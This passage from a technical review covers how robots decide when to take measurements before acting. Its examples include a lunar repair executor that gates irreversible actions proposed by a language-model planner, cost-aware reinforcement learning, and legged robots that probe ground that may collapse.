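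The guarantee holds only if the trusted starting facts are true, every conclusive reading is right, actions change only what the model specifies, and nothing changes between the last reading of the equipment's own sensors and the action that follows it. It covers only the preconditions engineers have listed. The rule would have helped the rover Spirit only if someone had labelled its drive irreversible and listed firm ground under the crust as a precondition.

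The second theorem gives a lower bound on the time a policy must spend settling undecided preconditions if it verifies every precondition of an irreversible action. The bound holds for any such policy that bases its decisions on the clock and the knowledge state. The executor's set of measurements achieves this minimum unless the robot could settle a fact faster another way, such as by handling an object and checking the result. The bound does not apply to a robot that accepts a small probability of failure, since that robot might not measure at all.

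The robot enters a *certified hold* if no set of measurements can settle the preconditions in time, if Earth refuses a request, or if the planner proposes a request too late. Unlike an ordinary halt, which means only that the robot has run out of instructions, a certified hold specifies the blocked action and comes with a proof that no policy of the kind just described could take that action during the rest of the mission. The proof assumes that every fact has at least one measurement without a deadline, except for approvals and the equipment states that the robot reads continuously.

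The certificate concerns the blocked action, though, which the mission may not need. As written, the algorithm would stop the robot when the planner requests an unnecessary approval too late, even if the robot could still finish the repair another way.

A third theorem states that a run eventually ends in either a verified goal or a certified hold. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists, and nobody can prove that a language model does this. In practice, the researchers stopped each run after 80 skills or 200 calls to the planner.

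### Deliberately bad plans and records

Huang and colleagues first tested the executor in a simplified simulation. A search program replaced the language model, and actions succeeded at random, at the rate seen in the more detailed simulation. They corrupted some plans by moving an irreversible action to the front or deleting the measurements before it. They also falsified entries in the inventory record. In the most extreme tests, they corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action, or falsified every entry.

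An irreversible action counted as hazardous if its precondition was false. Under the asymmetric rule, the robot took no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials with correct observations. It also took none under the cautious rule, which treats irreversible actions the same way. Under the optimistic rule, it took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

The researchers replayed all 2,033 of the optimistic rule's hazardous trials, including some with faulty observations. In 1,405 of them, the robot had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had checked but got an inconclusive result. False record entries accounted for only 12 of the trials, and deliberately corrupted plans for none. Even without corruption, only 48 of the 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a measurement before it.

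The search program looked for the shortest plan, so it favored assuming a condition over measuring it wherever the rule allowed. The 7% figure therefore applies only to this combination of rule and planner, and a more careful planner might do better under the same optimistic rule.

For the repair with no working spare, the researchers ran 28,000 trials with each rule, and Earth refused half of the requests. Under the asymmetric rule, the robot never pulled out the module before Earth answered. It finished the repair after approval in 14,022 trials and entered a certified hold after a refusal in 13,965. Under the optimistic rule, it pulled out the module too early in all but one trial, and Earth would have refused in about half of these.

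### Runs with the language model

The more detailed tests used the language model and a physics simulation of the rover, its arm and its cameras. The sixteen missions included routine repairs and deliveries, unexpected faults and false records.

In 58 runs under the asymmetric rule, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times on its own, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23, and the robot took no hazardous action, though 58 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few percent. In 36 runs under the optimistic rule, the robot took all 21 such actions, and eight were hazardous. Two were module removals, and the other six were handovers onto an occupied stand, each of which left the cargo on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up.

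Waiting to check also helped the robot finish its task. On the delivery to the occupied stand, it succeeded in five of seven runs under the asymmetric rule and two of nine under the optimistic rule.

The measurements usually took little time. The executor chose 19 sets of measurements before irreversible actions, and 17 consisted of a single plate read, the theoretical minimum. The other two needed a held-item check and took 153.6 s and 159.3 s, against a lower bound of 64.7 s. The bound is lower because it allows for evidence from ordinary actions, while the executor considers only dedicated measurements.

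The robot also completed 20 of 21 runs with unexpected faults, including some where a second fault followed the first. Two systems based on existing space software, PLEXIL and EUROPA, completed none of these missions with the procedures engineers had written beforehand. After engineers revised the procedures for six of the seven missions, PLEXIL completed four and the version with EUROPA completed all six. The revisions took about 39 minutes for one system and 224 minutes for the other. On routine deliveries the older systems were much faster, taking under 8 minutes compared with 20, so the language model is most useful when something unforeseen happens.

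### Wrong readings and wrong labels

The rule uses no probabilities, so the robot treats a fact as known after one conclusive reading. With the noisy hole sensor from the earlier example, it would cross after a single reading of no hole, although a hole would still be there in about one of every 40 crossings. The rule suits sensors that sometimes give no answer but never give a wrong one.

The simulated sensors mostly behaved this way. Only 0.26% of the conclusive judgments about an action's effects were wrong, but many judgments were inconclusive, including more than half of those about removing a module. Of 5,537 direct measurements, 0.72% were wrong.

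The researchers also introduced random errors into the observations in the simplified simulation. They saw no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. There were two in 1,000 trials at 5% and four at 10%. Most errors did no harm because a wrong value is dangerous only if it is used to decide whether a precondition of an irreversible action is met.

The average error rate of 0.72% can mislead because it mostly reflects plate reads, which made up about 85% of the measurements and were wrong 0.57% of the time. The quick readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong in 3 of 64 cases, and the held-item check was wrong in one of the two times the robot used it. Two checks are far too few to estimate a rate, but the robot relies on this check to identify what it is about to hand over. The simplified simulation also drew each error independently, whereas a shadow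 across a stand could spoil several readings in a row. The researchers plan to study such shared visual errors in their next tests.

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and the study's results show that this is hard. Huang and colleagues labelled only two actions as irreversible: handing over cargo and removing a module from an energized unit. They classed ordinary picking and placing as reversible, but the robot dropped items 10 times in 196 such actions, and five runs under the asymmetric rule ended with an item on the ground, out of reach. Their definition is based on what an action does when it works as intended, so it misses irreversible accidents. Spirit's drive at Troy was a similar case.

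Software can help label which actions can be undone. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a planning problem. Its program starts from every state that an action could lead to and searches for a way back to the state before the action. The way back may take several steps, as when an aircraft has to refuel before it returns. If the program finds no way back that works in every case, it can look for a subset of states in which the robot can undo the action.

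A robot on the Moon can safely swap a module if the unit is off, but it damages the connector if the unit is on. Huang and colleagues handle this by reading the unit's power state before every action. But Daum and colleagues check a model of the actions, so their program can't detect a danger that the model leaves out, such as an item slipping from the gripper.

### The time that verification takes

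Being equally cautious about every action slows the robot down. Huang and colleagues ran nine of the harder missions three times under each rule and divided each run's time by that of the fastest successful run on the same mission. The median ratio was 1.10 under the asymmetric rule and 1.50 under the cautious one. Measurements before irreversible actions took 39.9 s in total under each rule. Measurements before reversible actions took only another 68.6 s under the cautious rule, far too little to explain the difference. Most of the delay came from the additional movements around these measurements. The median run took 32 physical actions under the cautious rule and 24 under the asymmetric one.

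Too much caution can prevent a robot from measuring. The robot needs an empty gripper to read a plate. If it doesn't know whether it is holding something, it could try to put the item down, but the cautious rule requires it to know first that the stand is free, and it has to read the plate to find that out. In the simplified simulation, 319 trials under the cautious rule ran out of planner calls while the robot did not know whether, or what, it was holding. Under the asymmetric rule, the robot may try to put the item down anyway, and none of the trials with correct observations ended this way.

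The median run on the nine missions took longer under the asymmetric rule (991 s) than under the optimistic rule (801 s). The optimistic rule's median time ratio was still slightly worse, at 1.13, because the asymmetric rule was faster on four of the five missions where no irreversible action needed checking. The asymmetric rule's largest delays were limited to a few other missions, so they hardly affected the median.

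These times exclude the language model's thinking because the researchers stopped the mission clock during every call. The median call took 16.1 s, and all the calls in a run under the asymmetric rule took 744 s, nearly as long as the missions themselves. Thinking time doesn't affect safety, because the executor checks the deadlines just before the robot acts, but it does affect whether the robot finishes the mission. Even with thinking time excluded, the planner requested approval at 723.5 s in one of three runs with an early Earth-set, after the deadline of 616.5 s. Some measurements would also take longer if thinking time were included. The executor counted a question about a camera image as 0.02 s, but the model took 18.5 s to answer it, more than three times as long as a plate read.

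The largest delay came from measuring too late. In one delivery, where the record had mixed up the locations of three items, the executor required a 5.7 s plate read before the handover. The robot had already picked up the cargo, but it needed an empty gripper to read the plate. It had to put the item back, read the plate and pick the item up again, which took between 483 and 495 s. The median run on this mission took 1,177 s, compared with 412 s under the optimistic rule. Reading the plate before picking up the cargo would have avoided most of the delay, but the executor requires a measurement only once the planner has proposed the irreversible action.

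## Planning when to measure over a whole task

The flipper controller and the lunar executor each decide on one action at a time. A robot crossing a building makes hundreds of such choices, and they affect one another. If it skips a position fix now, it may be too uncertain to get through a doorway ten steps later. It therefore needs a plan that covers both its movements and its measurements.

### Decision processes with paid measurements

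The standard model for such planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The robot sees its state at every step, and standard algorithms can compute the best action for each state.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the robot doesn't see its state directly. It receives observations that may be noisy or incomplete, uses them to update its belief about the state, and chooses an action from that belief.

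A robot that can pay to see its state falls between these two cases. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, have the robot choose a pair at every step: a control action $a$, and a measurement choice $m$. In the simplest version, $m=1$ costs $c$ and reveals the new state exactly, while $m=0$ is free and reveals nothing. The robot looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward minus measurement costs,

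$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - C(m_t)\big)\right], \qquad C(0)=0,\; C(1)=c,$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

The measurement shows where the control action has taken the robot, so it can improve the next choice but can't prevent that action from going wrong. To check the ground before a risky step, the robot has to take the measurement one step earlier.

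Even this simple version takes a lot of computation to solve exactly, because the policy has to cover beliefs as well as states. A measurement reduces the belief to a single state, and each unmeasured step then spreads it out again in a way that depends on the action. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there can be $|S|\,|A|^k$ different beliefs after $k$ unmeasured steps. For one simulated drone with 39,204 states and 25 actions, that is up to 613 million beliefs after three steps. General POMDP planners don't list every belief, but they are still slow. In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) could not get results for their larger test environments from a method that relied on such a planner.

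### Learning to stop looking

Bellinger and colleagues' method, Amrl-Q, learns by trial and error. It keeps a Q-value for every pair of control action and measurement choice, and counts how often each action has led from one state to another. Pairs that include a measurement start with a small bonus, so the robot measures often at first. When it doesn't measure, the software estimates the new state from the counts. As these estimates improve, moving without measuring earns more reward because it avoids the penalty for measuring, and the robot gradually stops measuring.

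This approach suits a world where actions have predictable results. If "right" always moves the robot one cell to the right, the robot needs to see the result of each move only once. On four small simulated tasks, including a corridor and a taxi on a grid, Bellinger and colleagues report a higher return, after subtracting measurement costs, than two standard learning methods. But the standard methods had to measure at every step, and each measurement lowered their return, so they were easy to beat.

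A robot whose tracks slip needs to keep measuring its position, but Krale and colleagues point out that Amrl-Q always ends up with a policy that never measures. The algorithm updates the measured and unmeasured versions of a move with the same reward and next state, then subtracts the measurement cost from the measured version. The measured version therefore ends up with the lower value, however much the robot would gain from knowing where it had slipped to.

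### Act, then measure

Krale and colleagues' alternative chooses the control action first, as if all uncertainty were about to vanish, and then decides whether to measure.

Suppose a robot is in a smoke-filled corridor. If it drives forward, it will stop at door A with probability 0.8, or slip and stop at door B with probability 0.2. It has to turn left at A and right at B. The correct turn earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing. Taking a position fix subtracts $c$ points.

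The software begins with the values $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s,a)$ for a robot that can always see its state. This is an ordinary MDP, so they are relatively quick to compute. It averages them over the current belief $b$,

$$Q(b,a) \approx \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s,a),$$

and picks the action with the highest average. Here it drives forward, since a robot that could see the doors would then turn the right way.

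Next, the software predicts the belief after the move, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Without a fix, the best the robot can do is turn left and expect 0.8 points. With a fix it always turns correctly and gets $1-c$. The measuring value is the difference, $0.2-c$, so the robot pays for the fix if it costs no more than 0.2. In general,

$$\mathrm{MV}(b,a) = -c + \gamma \sum_{s'} b'(s')\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s',a_b)\right],$$

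where $b'$ is the predicted belief and $a_b$ is the best single action for that belief as a whole. This is the value of information from the puddle example minus the measurement's cost, recalculated at every step and with later rewards included.

The weak point is the choice of movement, which ignores what the robot will have to pay for measurements later. Suppose a narrow passage is slightly quicker than a wide one, but only for a robot that knows its exact position all the way through. The method picks the narrow passage and then pays for a fix at every step. Krale and colleagues prove that the loss can't be worse than this:

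$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\mathrm{ATM}}) \le \sum_t \gamma^t c,$$

where $V(\pi^*)$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V(\pi_{\mathrm{ATM}})$ that of act-then-measure. The proof uses a robot that measures at every step. That robot makes the best possible moves and loses only the fees, and act-then-measure does at least as well.

The bound guarantees a small loss only when the measurement penalty $c$ is small compared with the task's reward. In one set of tests, $\gamma$ was 0.95, $c$ was 0.05 and reaching the goal earned 1 point. With these values, the bound allows a loss of 0.40 points over ten steps and 1 point over an endless task. The bound also requires the robot to know the true transition probabilities.

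In the experiments, the robot had to learn these probabilities. One test closely resembles the corridor. A move works with probability 0.8, and the robot can then either finish, for 1 point if the move worked and 0 if it didn't, or go back and try again. Never measuring earns 0.8 on average, and measuring after every attempt earns $1-1.25c$. The table gives average returns after costs for the best policy and for three learning methods:

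| Cost of a measurement | Best possible | Act-then-measure | General POMDP planner | Amrl-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 0.82 in the last row is luck, since no policy can average more than 0.80 there. Every method stopped measuring at some cost levels where measuring would still have been worthwhile.

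The difference was larger on a 4 × 4 grid with holes, where every move had a 50% chance of carrying the robot two cells instead of one. Act-then-measure scored 0.75 after deductions for measuring, with 2.65 measurements per run. The general planner and Amrl-Q never measured and scored about 0.4. Adding the deductions back suggests that Act-then-measure reached the goal in about 88% of runs, roughly twice as often as the others. On a more slippery grid, where the robot often slid sideways, no method scored above 0.04. Act-then-measure's scores fell quickly as the grid grew. Most of these results average only five repetitions.

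### When the model is uncertain

In an unfamiliar environment, a robot has only rough estimates of the transition probabilities. In *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) let each probability lie anywhere within a range and look for the policy that does best in the worst case. They found that a wider range can make the robot measure less.

An example adapted from theirs shows why. A robot can cross a damaged walkway, which gains 1 point if the walkway is sound and loses 1 if it isn't, or take a detour worth 0. Inspecting the walkway subtracts 0.2 points. If the walkway is unsound with probability $p$, inspecting first scores $(1-p)-0.2$ on average. At $p=0.5$ that is 0.3, so the robot should inspect. But if the robot knows only that $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, a worst-case planner assumes 0.9. Inspecting would then score -0.1, so the robot takes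 the detour instead. That is safe, but the walkway may well be sound, and the robot never finds out.

The worst case also depends on whether the robot measures. Suppose a move leads to one of two rooms with unknown probabilities. Each room has a different correct action, which earns 1 in the first room and 0.8 in the second, and the wrong action earns 0. If the robot measures, the worst case is always landing in the second room, where it earns 0.8 minus the penalty for measuring. If it doesn't, the worst case is a mix of the two rooms in which either action earns 0.44 on average. Measuring is therefore worthwhile for a penalty of up to 0.36. A planner that assumed the second room in both cases would never measure, because it would treat the robot's location as already known.

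Krale and colleagues propose a remedy called measurement leniency. The robot keeps the movements of the worst-case policy but takes extra measurements when they are worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. At the walkway, the robot would inspect if that model used the midpoint, $p=0.5$. The robot loses at most $c$ per step from extra measurements, so the bound on its total loss is the same as before.

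They tested this in a simulated 10 × 10 maze, where the robot chose between steady moves of one or two cells and gambles that either moved it three cells or left it where it was. Two of the three lenient versions did slightly worse than the strict one when the moves were about as unreliable as the robot had planned for, but better when the moves were clearly more reliable. For the drone with 39,204 states, leniency made no significant difference. The worst-case methods got that drone to its goal more often than a simpler pessimistic planner did, but they took so many measurements that their return after costs was slightly lower. The researchers leave open whether leniency helps in realistic settings.

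### When measuring does harm

A fixed fee is also a poor description of some measurements. A power-hungry sensor drains the battery, and the robot may feel the effect only much later, when it can't get back. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, let a measurement change the states that follow. In their model, the measurement comes before the control action. Let $V_1$ be the best expected future reward after measuring and $V_0$ the best without measuring. The advantage of measuring at belief $b$ is

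$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[V_1(s)-V_0(s)\right]}_{\text{delayed effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[V_0(s)\right]-V_0(b)}_{\text{immediate effect}}.$$

The immediate effect of a measurement is the benefit of choosing the next action with full knowledge. This effect is never negative, but the delayed effect can be. If a laser sweep improves the next turn by 0.2 points but uses power that would have been worth 0.3 points later, the robot should not take it. A planner that subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.05 points per sweep would take it. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the same sweep does little harm when the battery is full and a lot when it is nearly empty. The planner therefore has to include the battery's charge in the state.

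Gao and colleagues tested a learning method based on this model in a health application. The software decided each day whether to suggest a walk to a user and whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active. Too many surveys made users less engaged, which made later suggestions less effective. The researchers used 42 simulated users, modelled on participants in a real study, and repeated each test 50 times.

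Always sending surveys worked best when they did no harm, and the learning method came close. When surveys did harm, the results depended on how much harm they did and on whether the user's hidden commitment changed the best suggestion. In some of these cases, the learning method clearly beat both always and never sending surveys. In others, never sending them was best, partly because the learning method had to send surveys to discover that they did harm. A version of act-then-measure generally did worse because it had to sort continuous quantities into a few categories and treat the harm as a fixed penalty.

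### Moving in order to see

In the models so far, the robot can take the same measurements wherever it is. A real sensor often needs a line of sight, so the robot may have to move before it can measure. Act-then-measure handles this badly because it never moves the robot just to take a measurement. It chooses each movement as if the next step will remove all uncertainty.

Suppose a robot can take a 20 m route through a door that is open with probability 0.6, or a 40 m route that is certainly clear. The door is 18 m along the short route. If the robot drives up to the door and turns back when it is closed, it travels 42.4 m on average, which is more than the 40 m route. The robot can also see the door from a side passage 3 m from the start. If it looks from there first and takes the short route only when the door is open, it travels 34 m on average, including the 6 m round trip to the passage,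 which act-then-measure would count as wasted.

MacDonald and Smith's route planner, which weighs the information from a sensing action against the driving it requires, can find such detours. Looking from the side passage provides the same 0.97 bits of information about the door as driving up to it, but takes only 6 m of driving. Reaching the door takes 18 m, plus another 18 m to come back if it is closed.

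A detour can also reduce the robot's uncertainty about its own position. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) describes a simulated robot that gets better measurements in bright areas. It starts out too uncertain of its position to pass between two obstacles, so it drives to a light first and then goes through the gap. The planner took 2.1 seconds to find a path that met all the task's requirements and 83 seconds to finish its search, whereas another solver took 170 seconds. On a second task, the other solver ran for 204 seconds and produced a path that broke the requirements.

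### Postponing the choice between targets

Sometimes the robot doesn't know which destination is right. A rescue drone may detect four heat sources, only one of which is a survivor. If it picks one too early, it may waste its energy on the wrong source, and if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to reach the survivor.

An existing method called deferred-decision trajectory optimization plans a path to each candidate and makes the paths coincide for as long as possible before they split. But it assumes that the true target will become known regardless of where the drone flies. Siahkali, Hou and Gupta (2026), in *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification*, add a term that draws the shared part of the path towards likely candidates, because readings are clearer at short range. Their planner minimises

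$$\sum_{j\ne r}\sum_k \mathbf{1}\{x_k^j \ne x_k^r\} \;+\; w\sum_k \rho^{k-1}\sum_j \pi(j)\,\phi\big(d(x_k^r,z^j)\big).$$

The first part counts the steps at which the path to candidate $j$ differs from a reference path $r$. The second part penalizes the distance $d$ between the reference path and each candidate's position $z^j$, weighted by the probability $\pi(j)$ that the candidate is the target. The function $\phi$ returns the distance or its square, $\rho$ gives earlier steps more weight, and $w$ sets the importance of sensing. Every path must reach its candidate within the time and energy limits.

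In simulation, a quadrotor had to reach the true target among four candidate targets, taking one noisy reading at each of 20 time steps. Each method was run 100 times. When the drone replanned after each step, the original method reached the true target in 33% of runs, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the new method, with squared distance as its sensing term, reached it in 53%. With a single plan fixed at the start, the original method succeeded in 35% of runs and the new method in 37%, although two other sensing terms raised the new method's result to 44%.

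Collecting more information didn't always help. A version whose sensing term followed the sensor's noise model more closely gathered almost twice as much information as the squared-distance version. But it forced the drone to choose a branch after about 8 steps instead of 15, and the drone reached the target in only 45% of runs.

Even the best version usually had to commit while very unsure, with an average probability of just 0.34 on the true target. Siahkali and colleagues prove that the chance of picking the wrong target is at most $\sum_j e^{-\Gamma_j/4}$, where $\Gamma_j$ is the information that separates the true target from wrong candidate $j$. With three wrong candidates, each $\Gamma_j$ would have to be about 16 to bring this bound below 5%. The average $\Gamma_j$ for the hardest candidate to rule out was 2.1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this test.

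The researchers also tried conformal prediction, which drops a candidate once its readings look too unlike those from known targets. With this rule, the new method reached the target in 61% of runs and the original in 53%, but with 100 runs each, the difference could be due to chance. Lowering the allowed risk of dropping the true target from 10% to 5% raised the result to 71%.

They prove that the drone can always reach every candidate it has kept, as long as it never restores one it has dropped. But the conformal guarantee covers the candidate set calculated at one fixed time. It doesn't cover a set that only shrinks, because the drone has a new chance of dropping the true target at each step. *Multi-Agent Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization with Anytime-Valid Target Retention for Moving Candidates* (2026) addresses the harder case of several vehicles and moving candidates.

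### Exploring within a budget

A robot may know its exact position but not how it will respond to its controls. A racing car's safe cornering speed, for example, depends on the grip of its tyres, and gentle driving reveals little about it. Engineers call the problem of pursuing a task while learning such quantities *dual control*. A common approach adds a reward for informative manoeuvres, but the result depends heavily on the size of that reward, and the robot may keep exploring after it has learned enough.

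In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) limit exploration with a safety check and a budget. Their software keeps a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and removes those that contradict the measurements. If the assumed limit on measurement errors and disturbances is correct, the true value always stays within the range.

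Each time the software replans, it generates pairs of plans for several time spans. One plan in each pair includes an informative manoeuvre, and the other is a backup that simply continues the mission. Both have to pass the safety check. The software then predicts the cost of each plan, $J_I$ for the informative one and $J_B$ for the backup, and charges the difference to the exploration budget $B$:

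$$\text{spent so far} + \max\{0,\, J_I - J_B\} \le B.$$

Among the pairs that fit the budget, the software picks the one with the highest score $e^{-\lambda T}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how much the manoeuvre should narrow the ranges, $T$ is its duration, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score favours learning early. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 per second. A 2-second swerve that narrows the grip range by 0.20 scores 0.134, and a 4-second swerve that narrows it by 0.25 scores 0.112, so the car makes the shorter one. If no pair fits the budget, the car follows a safe backup. If the software can't find a new backup, the car continues with the plan the software had already approved.

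The budget limits the cost of exploration, but the selection rule doesn't check whether the knowledge gained will justify that cost. Near the end of a race, a car with budget left could still swerve to measure its grip, even with no corners left where the result would help. The budget also limits only the predicted cost, and Naveed and colleagues note that limiting the actual cost would require further assumptions.

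For a drone with unknown air drag, a plan must be safe for every drag value in the range and every disturbance up to a stated size. The requirement for the racing car is weaker: a plan must be safe with at least a set probability when the software draws grip values evenly from the range. A plan that fails only in the lowest 1% of the grip range meets a 99% requirement, but a car whose true grip lies there will crash. Both safety checks assume that the unknown quantities stay constant, which a wet patch on the track would violate.

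### Rewarding safety and requiring it

These methods differ in whether a high enough reward can justify an unsafe action:

| Method | What limits unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Bellinger and colleagues: Amrl-Q | Lost reward |
| Krale and colleagues: act-then-measure | Lost reward |
| Krale and colleagues: worst-case measuring | Lost reward, under the worst model in the range |
| Gao and colleagues: delayed harm | Lost reward, including later effects of measuring |
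| MacDonald and Smith: obstacle routes | The robot uses only connections that are certainly clear |
| Siahkali and colleagues: deferred choice | Every remaining target must stay within reach |
| Naveed and colleagues: dual control | Every new plan must pass a safety check |

Worst-case planning maximises the lowest expected reward but does not impose a safety constraint. If crossing the damaged walkway gained 100 points instead of 1 and the robot could not inspect it first, even the worst-case planner would cross, despite assuming a 90% risk that the walkway is unsound. Siahkali and colleagues impose a constraint on time and energy, but their drone can satisfy it and still fly to the wrong heat source.

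The small act-then-measure test shows how much a safety requirement might reduce the return. When each measurement subtracts 0.20 from the return, the best policy never measures and fails one time in five. If each failure were a fall, the robot would have to measure after every attempt to meet a safety threshold of 0.95. Its average return would drop only from 0.80 to 0.75, and it would never finish from the wrong state.

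A designer could add such a threshold to act-then-measure by removing every control action that fails it before the software chooses one. The robot would then need an action for staying in place and measuring, because sometimes no movement will pass until it has taken a measurement. The software would also have to apply the threshold when it calculates the measuring value. Otherwise it would compare measuring with a risky move that the robot is not allowed to make, and so undervalue the measurement.

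## Testing the ground by contact without causing the accident

A measurement can cause an accident immediately, as well as harm the robot later, for example by draining its battery. Cameras can't show for certain whether a floor will bear a robot's weight. The robot has to put weight on it to find out, and a weak floor may give way during the test.

The test itself must therefore be safe enough. In the hidden-hole example, a perfect measurement raised the robot's average score from −5 points to 7. Suppose the robot measures by pressing on the ground, and falls in with probability $r$ when it presses on a hole. One puddle in five hides a hole, and a fall loses 95 points more than a handover, so the average drops to $7 - 19r$. That is still better than the −5 for handing over whenever $r$ is below 0.63. By this scoring, the robot should test even if it falls into six of every ten holes it presses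 on. But if a fall may happen in at most 1% of cases, $r$ can't exceed 0.05. Legged robots keep $r$ low by standing on ground they have already tested while pressing one foot on untested ground.

### Walking on tested footholds

*Probe-before-step walking strategy for multi-legged robots on terrain with risk of collapse* (Tennakoon, Peynot and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for a 9.5 kg six-legged robot (hexapod). Only its two front legs test new ground. The middle and back legs step where the front legs have already pressed.

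Before each test, the robot shifts its body towards the foot that will press, so that it can press with more of its weight. But it keeps its centre of mass over the support polygon, the area enclosed by the other five feet, so those feet still hold the robot up if the ground collapses.

The foot then pushes straight down. An earlier version, *Safe terrain probing method for multi-legged robots operating on brittle surfaces* (Tennakoon and Kottege, 2018), ended the push when a leg motor reached its torque limit, the leg could reach no further, or another foot lifted off the ground. The robot records the hardest push that the ground withstood, rather than aiming for a fixed force, and treats this as the limit for that foothold. When it moves later, it shifts its body away from any foot whose load nears the limit.

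A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, detects whether the ground has collapsed. It uses the greatest force during the push, the force at the end, and how far the foot had moved at each point. When a brittle surface breaks, the force drops and the foot sinks.

Tennakoon and Kottege tested the idea on 47 samples of materials such as brick, gravel, ice, peat and styrofoam. They also tested the classifier on materials left out of its training. It recognised four of five collapses of thin ice and four of six collapses of 10 mm styrofoam. Two other types of classifier recognised all of these, but the later walking robot used the type that had missed some. A missed collapse is the more dangerous error, because the robot may then try to put its weight on the broken spot.

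When the walking robot detects a collapse, it returns the leg to its previous foothold and tries a second spot 10 cm behind the first. If the second spot also collapses, it stops.

Tennakoon and colleagues had the hexapod cross a 1.5 m platform with three styrofoam patches over empty space. It succeeded in all five runs. In one run, a patch held during the test, and the following legs also crossed it safely. On another platform, shredded paper covered a gap, and the robot stopped at the edge all five times.

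### How far one test extends

The middle and back feet can't land exactly where a front foot has pressed. Two feet can't occupy the same spot, so the robot places them about 2 cm apart, and its foot placement isn't perfectly accurate. Tennakoon and colleagues therefore assumed that if the tested point holds, all the ground within 7 cm of it will too.

They checked what happens when this is false by placing a 5 cm strip of thin balsa wood at different points along the robot's 30 cm stride. The robot crossed safely in all five runs when its front foot landed on the strip, and in all five when the strip was more than 7 cm from the tested point. When the front foot just missed the strip, so that the strip was within 7 cm of the tested point, the robot crossed in only one of five runs. In the other four, a middle or back foot broke the strip, and the robot fell through the platform and couldn't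 recover.

These dangerous positions take up 7 cm of the 30 cm stride. If such a strip were placed at random along the stride, the robot would fall through about 19% of the time, although five runs give only a rough estimate. In the first experiment, the researchers had placed the styrofoam patches where the robot would step on them, so its perfect record there doesn't reflect this risk. They suggest testing several points within each foothold, such as its edges.

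How far a measurement applies beyond the spot where it was taken also depends on the ground. In *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*, Wilson, Nachon and colleagues (2026) used robot legs to measure soil at two sites that resemble other planets. Among the dunes at White Sands, New Mexico, the ground changed gradually. On the face of one dune, a leg sank up to 4 cm into loose sand that resisted with less than 5 N. Five metres along, a light crust resisted with about 15 N before breaking. At 33 m, the resistance reached about 30 N at a depth of only 1 cm.

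On Mount Hood, a volcano in Oregon, the ground changed abruptly at the edges of ice patches, and breaks in the icy ground coincided with failures in the robot's walking. A geologist working with the robot wanted most measurements near the edges and few in the uniform areas between them. Measurements can also go out of date. One frozen patch visibly shrank within a few hours, so a robot that plans to retreat along its own tracks may have to test them again.

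### Pressing hard and staying balanced

*Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for calculating how much load each foothold of a four-legged robot will have to bear. Before each step, the software plans a full stride, in which every leg moves once, and finds the largest and smallest forces that the foot will exert in each of three directions during that stride. The foot then applies each of these forces to the ground for 100 ms while the robot stands on its other three feet. Testing the sideways forces as well as the vertical ones makes the robot more likely to notice a surface that would shift.

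If the foot moves more than 3 cm during the test, the robot treats the ground as collapsed. It lifts the foot, moves its body over the other three feet, and tries up to three other spots, 7.5 cm apart. If they all fail, it returns the foot to its last safe foothold and waits for a new direction from the user or a route planner.

If the first point holds, the foot also presses on four points around it, each one footpad radius (2.5 cm) away. Every leg tests its own footholds, so the robot relies much less than the hexapod on the assumption that neighbouring ground behaves alike.

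The robot has to shift its weight towards a foot to press hard on it, but it has to keep its weight over the other three feet to stay balanced if the ground gives way.

Suppose a 200 N robot whose feet form a rectangle tests the ground by pressing on it with one front foot. While the robot stands still with its centre of mass over the triangle formed by the other three feet, it can press with at most half its weight, or 100 N. Later in the stride, it lifts the other front foot. If its centre of mass is then ahead of the midpoint between the front and back feet by 5% of the distance between them, the tested foot has to bear 110 N. Ground that can hold only 105 N would pass the test and then break under the step.

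Medeiros and colleagues let the controller trade balance against pressing force, but gave balance far more weight. The planned force fell slightly short of what the step needed. Removing the balance requirement corrected the shortfall, but the centre of mass could then move outside the safe triangle. They also tried to press harder by letting the body accelerate, but this required more current and power than the robot's hardware allowed.

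The hexapod can press harder for its size than a quadruped can because its five other feet enclose a larger area. With the gait Tennakoon and colleagues chose, it pressed on a concrete floor with an average of about 60 N, more than 60% of its weight. If the test force falls short, the robot compensates by keeping later loads within the tested limit. A quadruped could follow the same rule, though it might have to take shorter or slower steps.

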